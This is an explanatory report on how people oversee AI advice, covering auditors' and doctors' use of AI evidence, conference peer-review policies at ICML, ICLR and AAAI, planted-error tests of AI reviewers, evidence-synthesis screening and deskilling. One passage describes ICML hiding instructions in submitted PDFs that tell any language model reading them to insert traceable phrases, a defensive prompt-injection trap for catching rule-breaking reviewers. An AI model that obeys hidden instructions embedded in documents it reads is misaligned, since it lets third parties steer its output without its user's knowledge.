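As IBM Think points out, the experiments tested no safeguards, such as uncertainty labels or links to sources. One reasonable safeguard to try is having reviewers record, before they see the advice, whether they can decide the case, with "cannot tell" as an option. The office could then look more closely at cases where a reviewer moves from "cannot tell" to a firm verdict without citing new evidence.

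### Good advice that people discount

Professionals sometimes give evidence from AI less weight than the same evidence from a colleague. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) examines this among financial auditors. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 senior audit staff from the Big Four accounting firms.

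The auditors examined a fictional bank that seemed to have set aside too little money for bad loans, overstating its earnings by $28 million. Evidence from the auditors' own firm contradicted the bank's figures. The researchers attributed the same evidence to the firm's human specialists in half the conditions and to its AI system in the other half. They also varied how the bank had made its estimate. The table shows the average correction the auditors proposed.

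| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Applied market data in a uniform way | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Relied on its staff's judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Auditors clearly discounted the AI's evidence only when the bank's method looked objective. That method could still be biased, because the bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices.

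The finding is less secure than the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misremembered details of the case, and when they included them again, the interaction between the source and the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. The estimate also had no known right answer, so the experiment shows unequal treatment of identical evidence but does not prove that the larger corrections were better.

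Later work suggests several reasons for the discount. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) argues that auditors use the source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they are not thinking hard about the evidence. If so, making them think harder might reduce under-use as well as over-reliance. Gies Business (2026) describes research in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice. The researchers tested whether a short self-affirmation exercise would help. *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* reports experiments in which auditors were more willing to rely on algorithms that could learn.

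This discount is not universal. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data on lay people who received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The advice changed their beliefs by similar amounts under both labels.

Doctors have also gained little from strong models. Everett and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others, which used the same cases as their own. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, although the model alone had a median score of 92% and doctors with their usual resources had a median of 74%. Everett and colleagues credit their own better results to the structured way in which doctors worked with the model. That may be right, but their trial also had fewer doctors who were using generative AI for the first time (8%, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

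Other trials have also had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that GPT-4 modestly improved patient-care decisions in a later trial, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors receive training or follow a structured process.

The ChatBench workers under-used good advice too. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% after they saw a model's response. But workers with GPT-4o reached only 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o got alone. When these workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and would have raised accuracy to 87.7%.

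The same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for workers using Llama-3.1-8b. Those workers could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use, and reading it seems to have helped them reject bad answers. Telling everyone to trust AI more would therefore have hurt this group while helping the other.

Kong and colleagues also estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That figure probably overstates the workers' error, because the ideal weight depends on how often the model gets each question right over many attempts, and workers saw only one response. The analysis covers only people who answered first, so it cannot show whether that order led them to underweight the evidence.

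### Putting the effort where it is needed

An office can try to avoid both problems by asking for more effort only on doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. In half of the trial, doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models.

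Doctors who received the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the case-specific warning caused the improvement. Half the recommendations were wrong, far more than in a normal office, so the warnings had more errors to correct than they usually would. An office that copies the idea should check whether red lights also lead people to reject good advice. Advice with a green light can still be wrong, because several models can make the same mistake.

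### Signs of over-reliance in recorded sessions

Records of how people work might help detect over-reliance even where no answer key exists. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people. Participants ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. The researchers then grouped similar sequences of actions and compared the groups with how many errors reached the final work.

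| Part of the work | People who let fewer errors through | People who let more errors through |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Read the instructions carefully | Skipped much of the initial reading |
| Using the response | Worked more independently after checking it | Kept going back to it |
| Copying | Often edited text after pasting it | Repeatedly copied whole sections |
| Moving around the page | Went to specific passages | Jumped to prominent, easily found areas |
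| Having doubts | – | Asked follow-up questions but accepted the error anyway |

The last row is a warning for offices that treat questioning the model as evidence of checking its answers. Someone can question an answer, receive a confident reply from the same model and still accept the original mistake. Consulting an outside source is better evidence that the person checked the answer.

These patterns are correlations from a study in which participants had limited time and instructions to use the chatbot. Copying a passage is also sensible when the passage is correct. An office could use the patterns to choose which sessions to examine more closely, but they are too weak to prove that a particular reviewer has been careless.

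Written work needs similar caution. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely 47 people's writing matched an AI suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and tone. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text more like it. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so this similarity shows influence, not over-reliance. They also built a screen that shows writers the overlap as they work. In a test with only four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they were reusing.

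## Setting rules for peer review and evidence synthesis

Scientific conferences and journals have less control than an office over what reviewers see on screen and when they see it, because most of their reviewers are volunteers who read papers on their own computers and can open a chatbot at any time. Organisers therefore set written rules for dividing the work between people and models, and a few have tested their rules on live submissions.

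Conferences are under pressure to let models help with peer review. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Many reviewers already use models. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at another large conference, ICLR 2026, as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

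### Five possible rules

| Rule | What the model does | What people do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing | Everything | ICML 2026, for some reviewers |
| Help with reading and wording | Explains the paper and related work, polishes text | Form every judgment and criticism | ICML 2026, for the other reviewers |
| Feedback on the draft | Comments on a review that a person has written | Write the review and decide whether to revise it | ICLR 2025 |
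| Labelled model review | Writes a separate review, marked as AI-generated | Write their own reviews and make the decision | AAAI-26, a large AI conference |
| Model review instead of human review | Writes the only routine review | An editor decides, and calls in a reviewer if needed | A 2026 proposal from two Harvard researchers |

Rules that ban reviewers from using generative models, or allow the models only for help with reading and wording, govern what reviewers do in private. An organiser that runs the model itself, for example to give feedback on drafts or produce a labelled review, knows which model ran, on which papers and when.

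Professional guidance mostly favours the more cautious options in the table. HighWire Press' *Real Experiments, Real Reactions* summarises the advice of bodies such as the Committee on Publication Ethics: human editors should make the final decision, generative AI should not produce or replace reviews, reviewers should disclose any use of AI, and nobody should upload manuscripts to public AI tools. A strict reading of this advice rules out even a model-written review that is labelled as such.

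### Two policies at one conference

ICML 2026 had two concurrent policies on language models in peer review. The conservative policy banned them at every stage. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or draft the review.

Authors could require the ban, and did so for 29.4% of the main-track papers. Of the other 16,877 papers, the organisers switched a random 10% to the ban and kept the rest under the permissive policy. The table compares these two groups. Area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, rated the quality of the reviews, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

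| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The only statistically significant differences were that reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer and area chairs liked them slightly more. Adjusting for length removed about half of that preference. The rest may not reflect better quality either, because an earlier experiment at another conference found that people give higher ratings to reviews that have been lengthened without adding useful information.

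The organisers also randomly assigned reviewers who were happy with either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, reviews from the limited-use group were 5.5% longer. Scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, and quality ratings did not differ.

### What the null result leaves open

The trial did not test whether models can judge papers, because both policies required reviewers to reach their own verdicts. If everyone complied, one would expect near-identical scores.

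Many reviewers did not follow the conference's rules on language models. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a model. Of 425 reviewers under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one explicitly prohibited use. They had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions (24.2%), to draft an outline or parts of the review (16.2%), or to identify strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). The true rates could well be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the conference had already caught and its respondents were a small and unusually diligent group.

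These breaches made the two groups more alike, which would hide part of any effect that models have. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified as human-written 48.2% of sampled reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% from those assigned to limited use. By that measure, the policy changed how only about 13 reviews in 100 were written.

The trial's margin of error allows an average difference in scores of about 0.07 points either way. If the whole difference came from those 13 reviews in 100, their scores could have moved undetected by roughly half a point on the six-point scale. The survey suggests a much wider gap in behaviour, since 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model. On that figure, the undetected change could be at most about a tenth of a point. Both measures of model use are flawed, because Pangram can't detect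 a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper, and the survey covered people who had chosen their policy as well as those assigned at random.

Equal average scores also don't mean the reviews were equally accurate, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. But the trial does show organisers that choosing between these two rules will hardly change scores or acceptance rates if reviewers follow them as loosely as real reviewers do.

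There is also reason to distrust reviewers' own reports of how much models help. Among reviewers who used a model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, and 83.7% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. Area chairs, however, saw almost no difference in review quality between the groups.

### Why the bans leak

ICML tried to catch reviewers who broke the ban by hiding instructions in each PDF sent out under the conservative policy. The instructions were for a language model to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident, and people checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation across roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000.

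The trap caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions. It flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. It works only if someone gives the PDF to a model and puts the model's text, including the trap's phrases, into the review, so a reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph doesn't trigger it. Several survey respondents called the method "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models can evade it.

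Text detectors cover more cases but can't tell allowed uses from prohibited ones. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study by Saha and others, who ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and a model had only polished them, which the permissive policy allows. Under a ban, even a low rate of false alarms would mean hundreds of wrongful accusations at a conference of this size.

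Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed. The rules did have gaps. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% of reviewers had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not cover. Another 22.8% had used one to expand notes into full text. This resembles the process described earlier, in which the reviewer states a judgment and the model writes it out, and the policy did not specify whether it counted as polishing or drafting.

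An organiser can close such gaps by listing specific tasks with examples, and reduce the temptation by assigning each reviewer fewer papers. Respondents also suggested that the conference supply its own model and log its use. The log would show what reviewers asked, but they could still use another model as well. If an organiser cannot see or prove a use, a rule against it mostly restrains honest reviewers.

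### Feedback after the reviewer has written

At ICLR 2025, reviewers wrote their reviews before an automated system commented on them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial with three groups of papers, in which none, a random half, or all of the reviews received automated feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted comments meant to reduce uninformative remarks. It commented on more than 20,000 reviews.

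Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* reports that they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. Their updated reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in the control group, and experts who did not know which reviews had received help found the assisted ones clearer and more informative.

The 80-word figure partly reflects who chose to revise. People who revise their reviews may have written longer ones to begin with, so it is fairer to compare everyone offered feedback with everyone not offered it. Feedback can also make a review clearer without making it more accurate. If a reviewer has misread the method, making the complaint more specific doesn't correct the mistake.

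The order protects the reviewer's first opinion. *This is the Alignment journal development blog series* describes a similar safeguard at a new journal on AI alignment, which plans to show reviewers a full AI report only after they have submitted their own, to avoid anchoring.

Gans (2026) argues in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that this safeguard is incomplete, because reviewers who know in advance which issues the model will check may investigate different ones. For example, a reviewer who expects the model to check the statistics might skip them. Gans also proposes a way to compare policies without knowing which papers are good. The journal randomly varies who receives the model's assessment, then compares how much reviewers disagree under each level of sharing.

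### A labelled model review beside the human ones

AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one review marked as AI-generated. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could test the mathematics by running code and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

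The model gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Each paper also had at least two human reviews at that stage, and people made every decision.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews were rated better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. They scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent had not considered. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

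These ratings are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from a model. Authors supplied 2,500 of the 3,825 ratings of human reviews but only 575 of the 2,009 ratings of AI reviews. Authors also favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the pooled figures depend partly on the mix of respondents for each type of review.

Only 13.8% of committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Nearly half (46.6%) thought it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a person would probably have raised.

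### How much the criticisms overlap

If a model repeats what the human reviewers say, its labelled review only gives people more to read. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured the overlap between human and model criticisms on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They split the human reviews into single criticisms and had three models write up to five criticisms per paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. Another model, which was tested against pairs of criticisms that people had labelled, judged which criticisms made the same point about the same part of a paper.

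The human reviews had no match for 26% of the models' criticisms. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, close to the rate for criticisms that people had also made, but they less often considered these criticisms highly significant.

One model covered about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second person covered about 26%. By this measure, replacing one person on a panel with a model loses little variety. Using only models is riskier, because an author with three model reviews would miss more than half of the human criticisms. Three models together commented on the same parts of a paper as 83% of those criticisms, but made the same point as only 46% of them.

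The models' criticisms also overlapped more than people's did. When the researchers paired criticisms from two different models, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two people. Short lists inflate this measure. For example, one match between two lists of four criticisms is 6% of the possible pairs, while two matches between two lists of nine are only 2.5%. But this effect is far too small to explain a sevenfold gap.

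The quality ratings depend on the cap of five criticisms in a similar way. "Fully positive" here means correct, highly significant and well supported.

| | Correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

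Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the cap a stricter test for the models, but it may have raised the models' percentages, because the models had to pick their most important points while people could also list typos and small requests. In absolute numbers, the top-rated human reviewers supplied about twice as many criticisms rated fully positive as GPT-5.2 did (544 ratings against 259). Nobody knows whether the models' percentages would stay as high in longer reviews.

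*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a median of 36 concerns per review by a GPT model and 11 per human review. The model's reviews covered more of the concerns people had raised, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. The model's reviews covered only 46% of the concerns classed as essential. An editor who adopts a labelled review should probably limit its length and ask for the most serious concerns first.

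### Tests with planted errors

Overlap with human reviewers can't reveal a fault that everybody misses. Planting errors in papers gives researchers an answer key.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. For example, one paper lost its statements about preregistration and about having reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that they were missing.

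Pooling looks more useful here than the overlap among the models on the *Nature* papers would suggest. This may be because models limited to five points tend to raise the same major ones, whereas Litvak's systems could list everything they found.

The eleven systems in Litvak's main results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak did not count false alarms. Some comments that matched no planted error will have identified flaws already in the papers, and others will have been wrong, but someone has to read them all to find out. A journal can't choose a tool only by how many errors it catches, because the tool that comments most has the best chance of catching one.

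The scores also depend on how hard the errors were. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and the final set took several rounds to design. A model also did the scoring, with spot checks by Litvak. The score of 71 out of 100 therefore doesn't estimate how many real errors a model would find. The result on omissions is more practical, because a journal can keep a fixed list of required statements and have a person or a simple program check that each is present.

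Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors, of which their five-stage system caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Of the errors about a paper's significance, the stage devoted to that subject caught 53%, but the finished review mentioned only 45%. The system dropped some errors it had already found, which is a reason to keep the intermediate notes.

Neither study had people look for the same errors. A newer test on clinical trials includes a human comparison, though not a fair one. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors planted in three papers for a 2008 study, in which 607 human reviewers had found 27%. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found a good reason to reject the paper. The models could also draw on later standards for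 running trials. Even so, all 15 models tested found more than half of the errors, so it is hard to argue that human reviewers are better at this task.

### Could journals drop routine human review?

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard think some journals could use generative models for peer review. Times Higher Education describes their 2026 study of 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission. They had a Claude Opus model review the same papers and GPT-5.5 compare each pair of reviews. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

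King had expected the study to justify human reviewing, and the reviews that did worse came from his own institute's service. The human reviewers were paid and motivated, so the comparison was not with careless work.

Under their most "realistic" proposal, an author submits the paper, an AI review produced with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor reads all three, may run another AI review with private prompts, and asks for a human review only if it seems necessary. King says that AI reviews also lack the politeness that makes human reviewers soften their criticism.

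However, the study's judges did not have the papers, according to *The Machine Starts*, a critique by a political scientist. They could tell whether a review was thorough, clear and well organised, but they couldn't check whether its criticisms were true. They also scored reviews against a fixed list of criteria, which rewards a review that covers every heading over one that concentrates on a single fatal flaw. King and Worthington acknowledge that models tend to prefer AI-written text, but they ran no test to separate a preference for form from one for substance.

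The sample of human judgments is also small. If each of the three editors judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 judgments, on only ten papers.

Results can differ when the judges read the paper, as they did in the *Nature*-family study. Those scientists thought GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers and the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. These are strong results for a model that is no longer new, but it was still judged worse than the top-rated reviewer on about half the papers, and the scientists found more factual mistakes in its criticisms than in that reviewer's. The studies used different models and papers, so this doesn't prove that access to the papers made the difference.

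King and Worthington's measurements also don't fully cover what they propose. A rapidPeer review helps an author improve a draft. A journal review also helps an editor decide whether to publish, which requires knowing how much each flaw matters and how important the work is. Respondents at AAAI-26 complained most often about this kind of judgment. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, James Zou, who worked on the ICLR feedback trial, also sees models as good at finding errors and gaps but limited in judging relative significance.

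If models judged whether papers were good enough to publish, the choice of model would set the standard. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six models rate the same 150 papers. When the papers carried a statement that their authors had used no AI, three of the models each rated at least 96% of them "weak accept" or better, while another gave such ratings to 80%. Switching models could therefore change a journal's acceptance rate even if its policy stayed the same.

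Authors would also adapt, for example by running the official prompt on drafts until it produced no serious objections. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that people can game any automated rule for directing attention, so journals should state their assumptions and decide which side effects they will accept. Keeping prompts private would make gaming harder, but authors could no longer see the standard they had to meet.

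Those who want to leave judgment to people make arguments that better benchmark scores would not answer. *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, published in Times Higher Education, argues that a reviewer belongs to the same community as the author, has a stake in whether the finding is true, and can be questioned and persuaded. In the ICML survey, 11.8% of the reviewers who explained why they hadn't used a model, and 22.0% of the area chairs, said that reviewing is a human activity whatever models can do. King himself asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science, and he and Worthington warn that models may push research towards conventional ideas.

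This position also has a weakness, because human verdicts are unreliable. In experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, two committees independently reviewed the same papers, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Accountability is also worth less if the accountable person pasted in a chatbot's report. Reviewers therefore need time to exercise their own judgment, as well as a rule that requires it.

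The evidence better supports adding a labelled model review to human reviews than replacing human reviews with it. The model finds errors that people miss but also misses points that people raise, and the label lets an editor discount its review where the model is weak. Of 1,457 respondents at ICML, 53.9% favoured some kind of pilot and 29.9% wanted no fully automated reviews. Whether the extra review leads to better decisions remains untested. A conference could test this by planting errors in some papers, giving a random half of all its papers the extra review, and counting how many planted errors remain unnoticed at the final decision.

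### Evidence synthesis

A systematic review answers a question, such as whether a drug works, by finding and assessing all the relevant studies under rules the team sets in advance. In medicine, a review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. Much of that time goes to screening, in which two or three researchers may read tens of thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full.

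Older software lists the most promising abstracts first and leaves the decisions to people. Generative tools can make those decisions, and some also search the literature and write the summary. Researchers have begun to publish work that depends on these tools. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help identify 4,609 studies, a volume they considered hard to handle manually.

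In November 2025, four leading evidence synthesis organisations (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position statement on responsible use of AI. The statement allows AI but leaves reviewers responsible for the result, and it requires rigorous testing of a tool before it becomes part of a review. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who co-wrote the statement, told The New Republic that teams need to validate a tool in the specific review where they plan to use it, and that no tool yet had the evidence for a "blanket roll-out". Farhad Shokraneh, who specialises in systematic reviews, objected that the guidance covers what people should do but not how to do it.

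Two people often screen the same abstracts independently so that one can catch what the other misses. A model is a natural candidate for the second screener. Flemyng's caution applies here too, so each team has to establish for itself how well its model screens.

The number of relevant studies that both the person and the model miss matters most. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant, and the person and the model each miss 20. If their misses are independent, the review loses about two studies. If half of the person's misses are also missed by the model, it loses ten. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the number of shared misses, just as it was to the rare defects in the court files.

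Relevant studies are rare, so the test requires a large sample. A random sample of 500 abstracts would contain about ten of them, and a model that found all ten could still be missing a quarter of the rest. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, the model would have to find 59 out of 59, the same number as in the earlier calculation for releasing answers without review. People would first have to screen almost 3,000 abstracts to find that many relevant studies. In a review of 10,000 abstracts, this screening would cancel much of the labor saved by using the model, but in a review of 50,000 the test is clearly worthwhile.

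During the test and afterwards, the person should screen without seeing the model's choices, and a third reader should settle disagreements. The team should also save the prompt, the model version and every decision, because these tools can return a different set of studies when asked the same question again, and others must be able to check how the review reached its conclusion.

Even a perfect screener can assess only the studies that the search found. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, warns that AI tools give a "false sense that everything has been searched" when they lack access to some of the databases. A team that uses a model for screening still needs a person who knows where to search for studies.

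## Keeping human checking real over time

A pilot shows how well people and a model work together at launch. After that, the vendor updates the model, reviewers gain experience or leave, and the queue usually grows. Any of these changes can weaken the human check while the written procedure stays the same.

### Better models give people less reason to check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a single worker weighs the effort of checking against its benefit. The model predicts what a rational worker would do, but the paper does not report how workers have behaved in practice.

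The worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI system. After giving it to the AI, the worker chooses how much effort, s, to put into checking the answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The choice depends on these quantities:

- **p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>w</sub>** are the chances that the AI and the worker get the task right.
- **φ(s)** is the chance that the worker notices an AI error after effort s. No effort catches nothing, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before.
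- **C<sub>v</sub>(s)** is the cost of that checking to the worker.
- **C<sub>w</sub>** is the cost of doing the task by hand, which the worker also pays after finding an error.
- **b and ℓ** are what the worker gains from a right result and loses from a wrong one.

The worker's net benefit from checking is:

(1 − p<sub>a</sub>) × [(b + ℓ) × p<sub>w</sub> − C<sub>w</sub>] × φ(s) − C<sub>v</sub>(s)

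The first factor is the chance that there is an error. The term in square brackets is the value of finding it, which is the benefit of possibly turning a loss into a gain minus the work of redoing the task. The worker stops checking when the expected benefit doesn't justify even the first bit of effort.

This example mostly uses Huang and colleagues' illustrative values. The worker gains 8 points for a right result, loses 6 for a wrong one, and is right 75% of the time. Redoing a task subtracts 2.5 points and a full check subtracts 1. The term in square brackets is then 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. Suppose checking initially catches errors at a rate of 0.8 per unit of effort. The first bit of checking then gains the worker 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 points per unit, multiplied by the AI's error rate, and uses 1 point per unit. The worker therefore stops checking once the error rate falls below 1/6.4, or about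 16%.

| AI accuracy | AI errors the worker catches | Final results right | Final results right with full checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 33% | 74% | 77% |
| 75% | 21% | 79% | 83% |
| 85% | None | 85% | 90% |

Final results improve as the AI improves, but the human contribution shrinks to nothing. The office has more at stake than the worker. In the same example, it gains 14 points from a right result, loses 12 from a wrong one and bears only 30% of the worker's effort. By the same formulas, the office would want full checking in all three rows, and at least some checking until the AI was right about 98% of the time. When the AI is right between 84% and 98% of the time, a worker who is neither lazy nor biased does no checking, although the office would still want some.

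A better AI can even lower quality. For example, a worker may be quick at the task, so that doing it by hand subtracts only 1 point, but poor at spotting AI errors. With the same stakes, this worker does the task by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. When the AI improves to 70%, the worker starts passing on its answers unchecked, and accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

An office can respond by rewarding checking or by making it easier. In the first example, the worker stops checking once the AI is 84% accurate. A reward of 0.2 points for a full check raises that threshold to 87.5%, and doubling the rate at which effort catches errors raises it to 92%. Training might achieve that doubling, as might a screen that shows the relevant line of the file beside each recommendation, like the one in the Los Angeles court study.

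Huang and colleagues did not test either remedy on people. Rewarding effort also requires a way to observe it, and time on screen or links opened are poor evidence of careful checking. Bonuses for accuracy are easier to administer. They reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments but not in the fact-checking experiment.

The paper applies the model to one real clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician was right on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone was right on 36.8%. Each case took about a third less time with the AI. If the clinician delegated every case and then checked the AI's answer, these figures imply that checking caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But 36.8% and 39.5% differ by a single case, so the 9% is little more than an illustration of how to fit the formulas to data.

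### Help that stops helping

Practice can also change which kind of help works. Jain and colleagues ran another round of their fact-checking experiment with the same AI assistant after the online workers in their pool had gained experience, and the results were different.

| | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters, all 1,918 sentences | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| Unaided raters, 280 low-confidence sentences | 67.3% | 74.1% |
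| Search results and quotations, same 280 | 73.3%, a clear gain | No clear difference from unaided raters |
| Full output with verdict and confidence, same 280 | No clear difference from unaided raters | 70.0%, clearly worse than unaided raters |

A likely reason is that better raters already had more answers right, so the quotations could correct fewer mistakes and a wrong verdict could turn more right answers into wrong ones. Routing to practised raters was still more accurate than using the AI alone. Total accuracy was 90.5% when the raters saw quotations, 88.9% when they saw the full output, and 90.3% when they had no help.

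The experiment does not prove that practice caused the change, because it did not randomly assign raters to gain experience. The better raters may have been more likely to come back, and some had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams. Either way, the help that suited an office's reviewers at launch may not suit the people who do the work a year later.

The researchers saw the harm only because they measured unaided raters again. The office should therefore keep comparing reviewers' work with and without help, and change or remove the help when it no longer improves their reviews. New reviewers may still benefit from quotations that experienced colleagues don't need, so the office should assess the two groups separately.

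### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software in these studies, which is not a generative model, draws a box around anything in the video that might be a polyp, without giving reasons.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies done without it, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

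Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, suspects that doctors had begun to wait for the box and paid less attention without it. KIOS's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* also quotes a sceptic, Johan Hulleman of Manchester University, who thinks three months is very short for losing a skill built over decades. Hulleman adds that the patients may have differed between the two periods, and that nobody knows how many polyps there were to find. The study did not assign procedures at random, so seasonal changes or other trends could also explain the drop. The Polish researchers described the work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to critics, which was published alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

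A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

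| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
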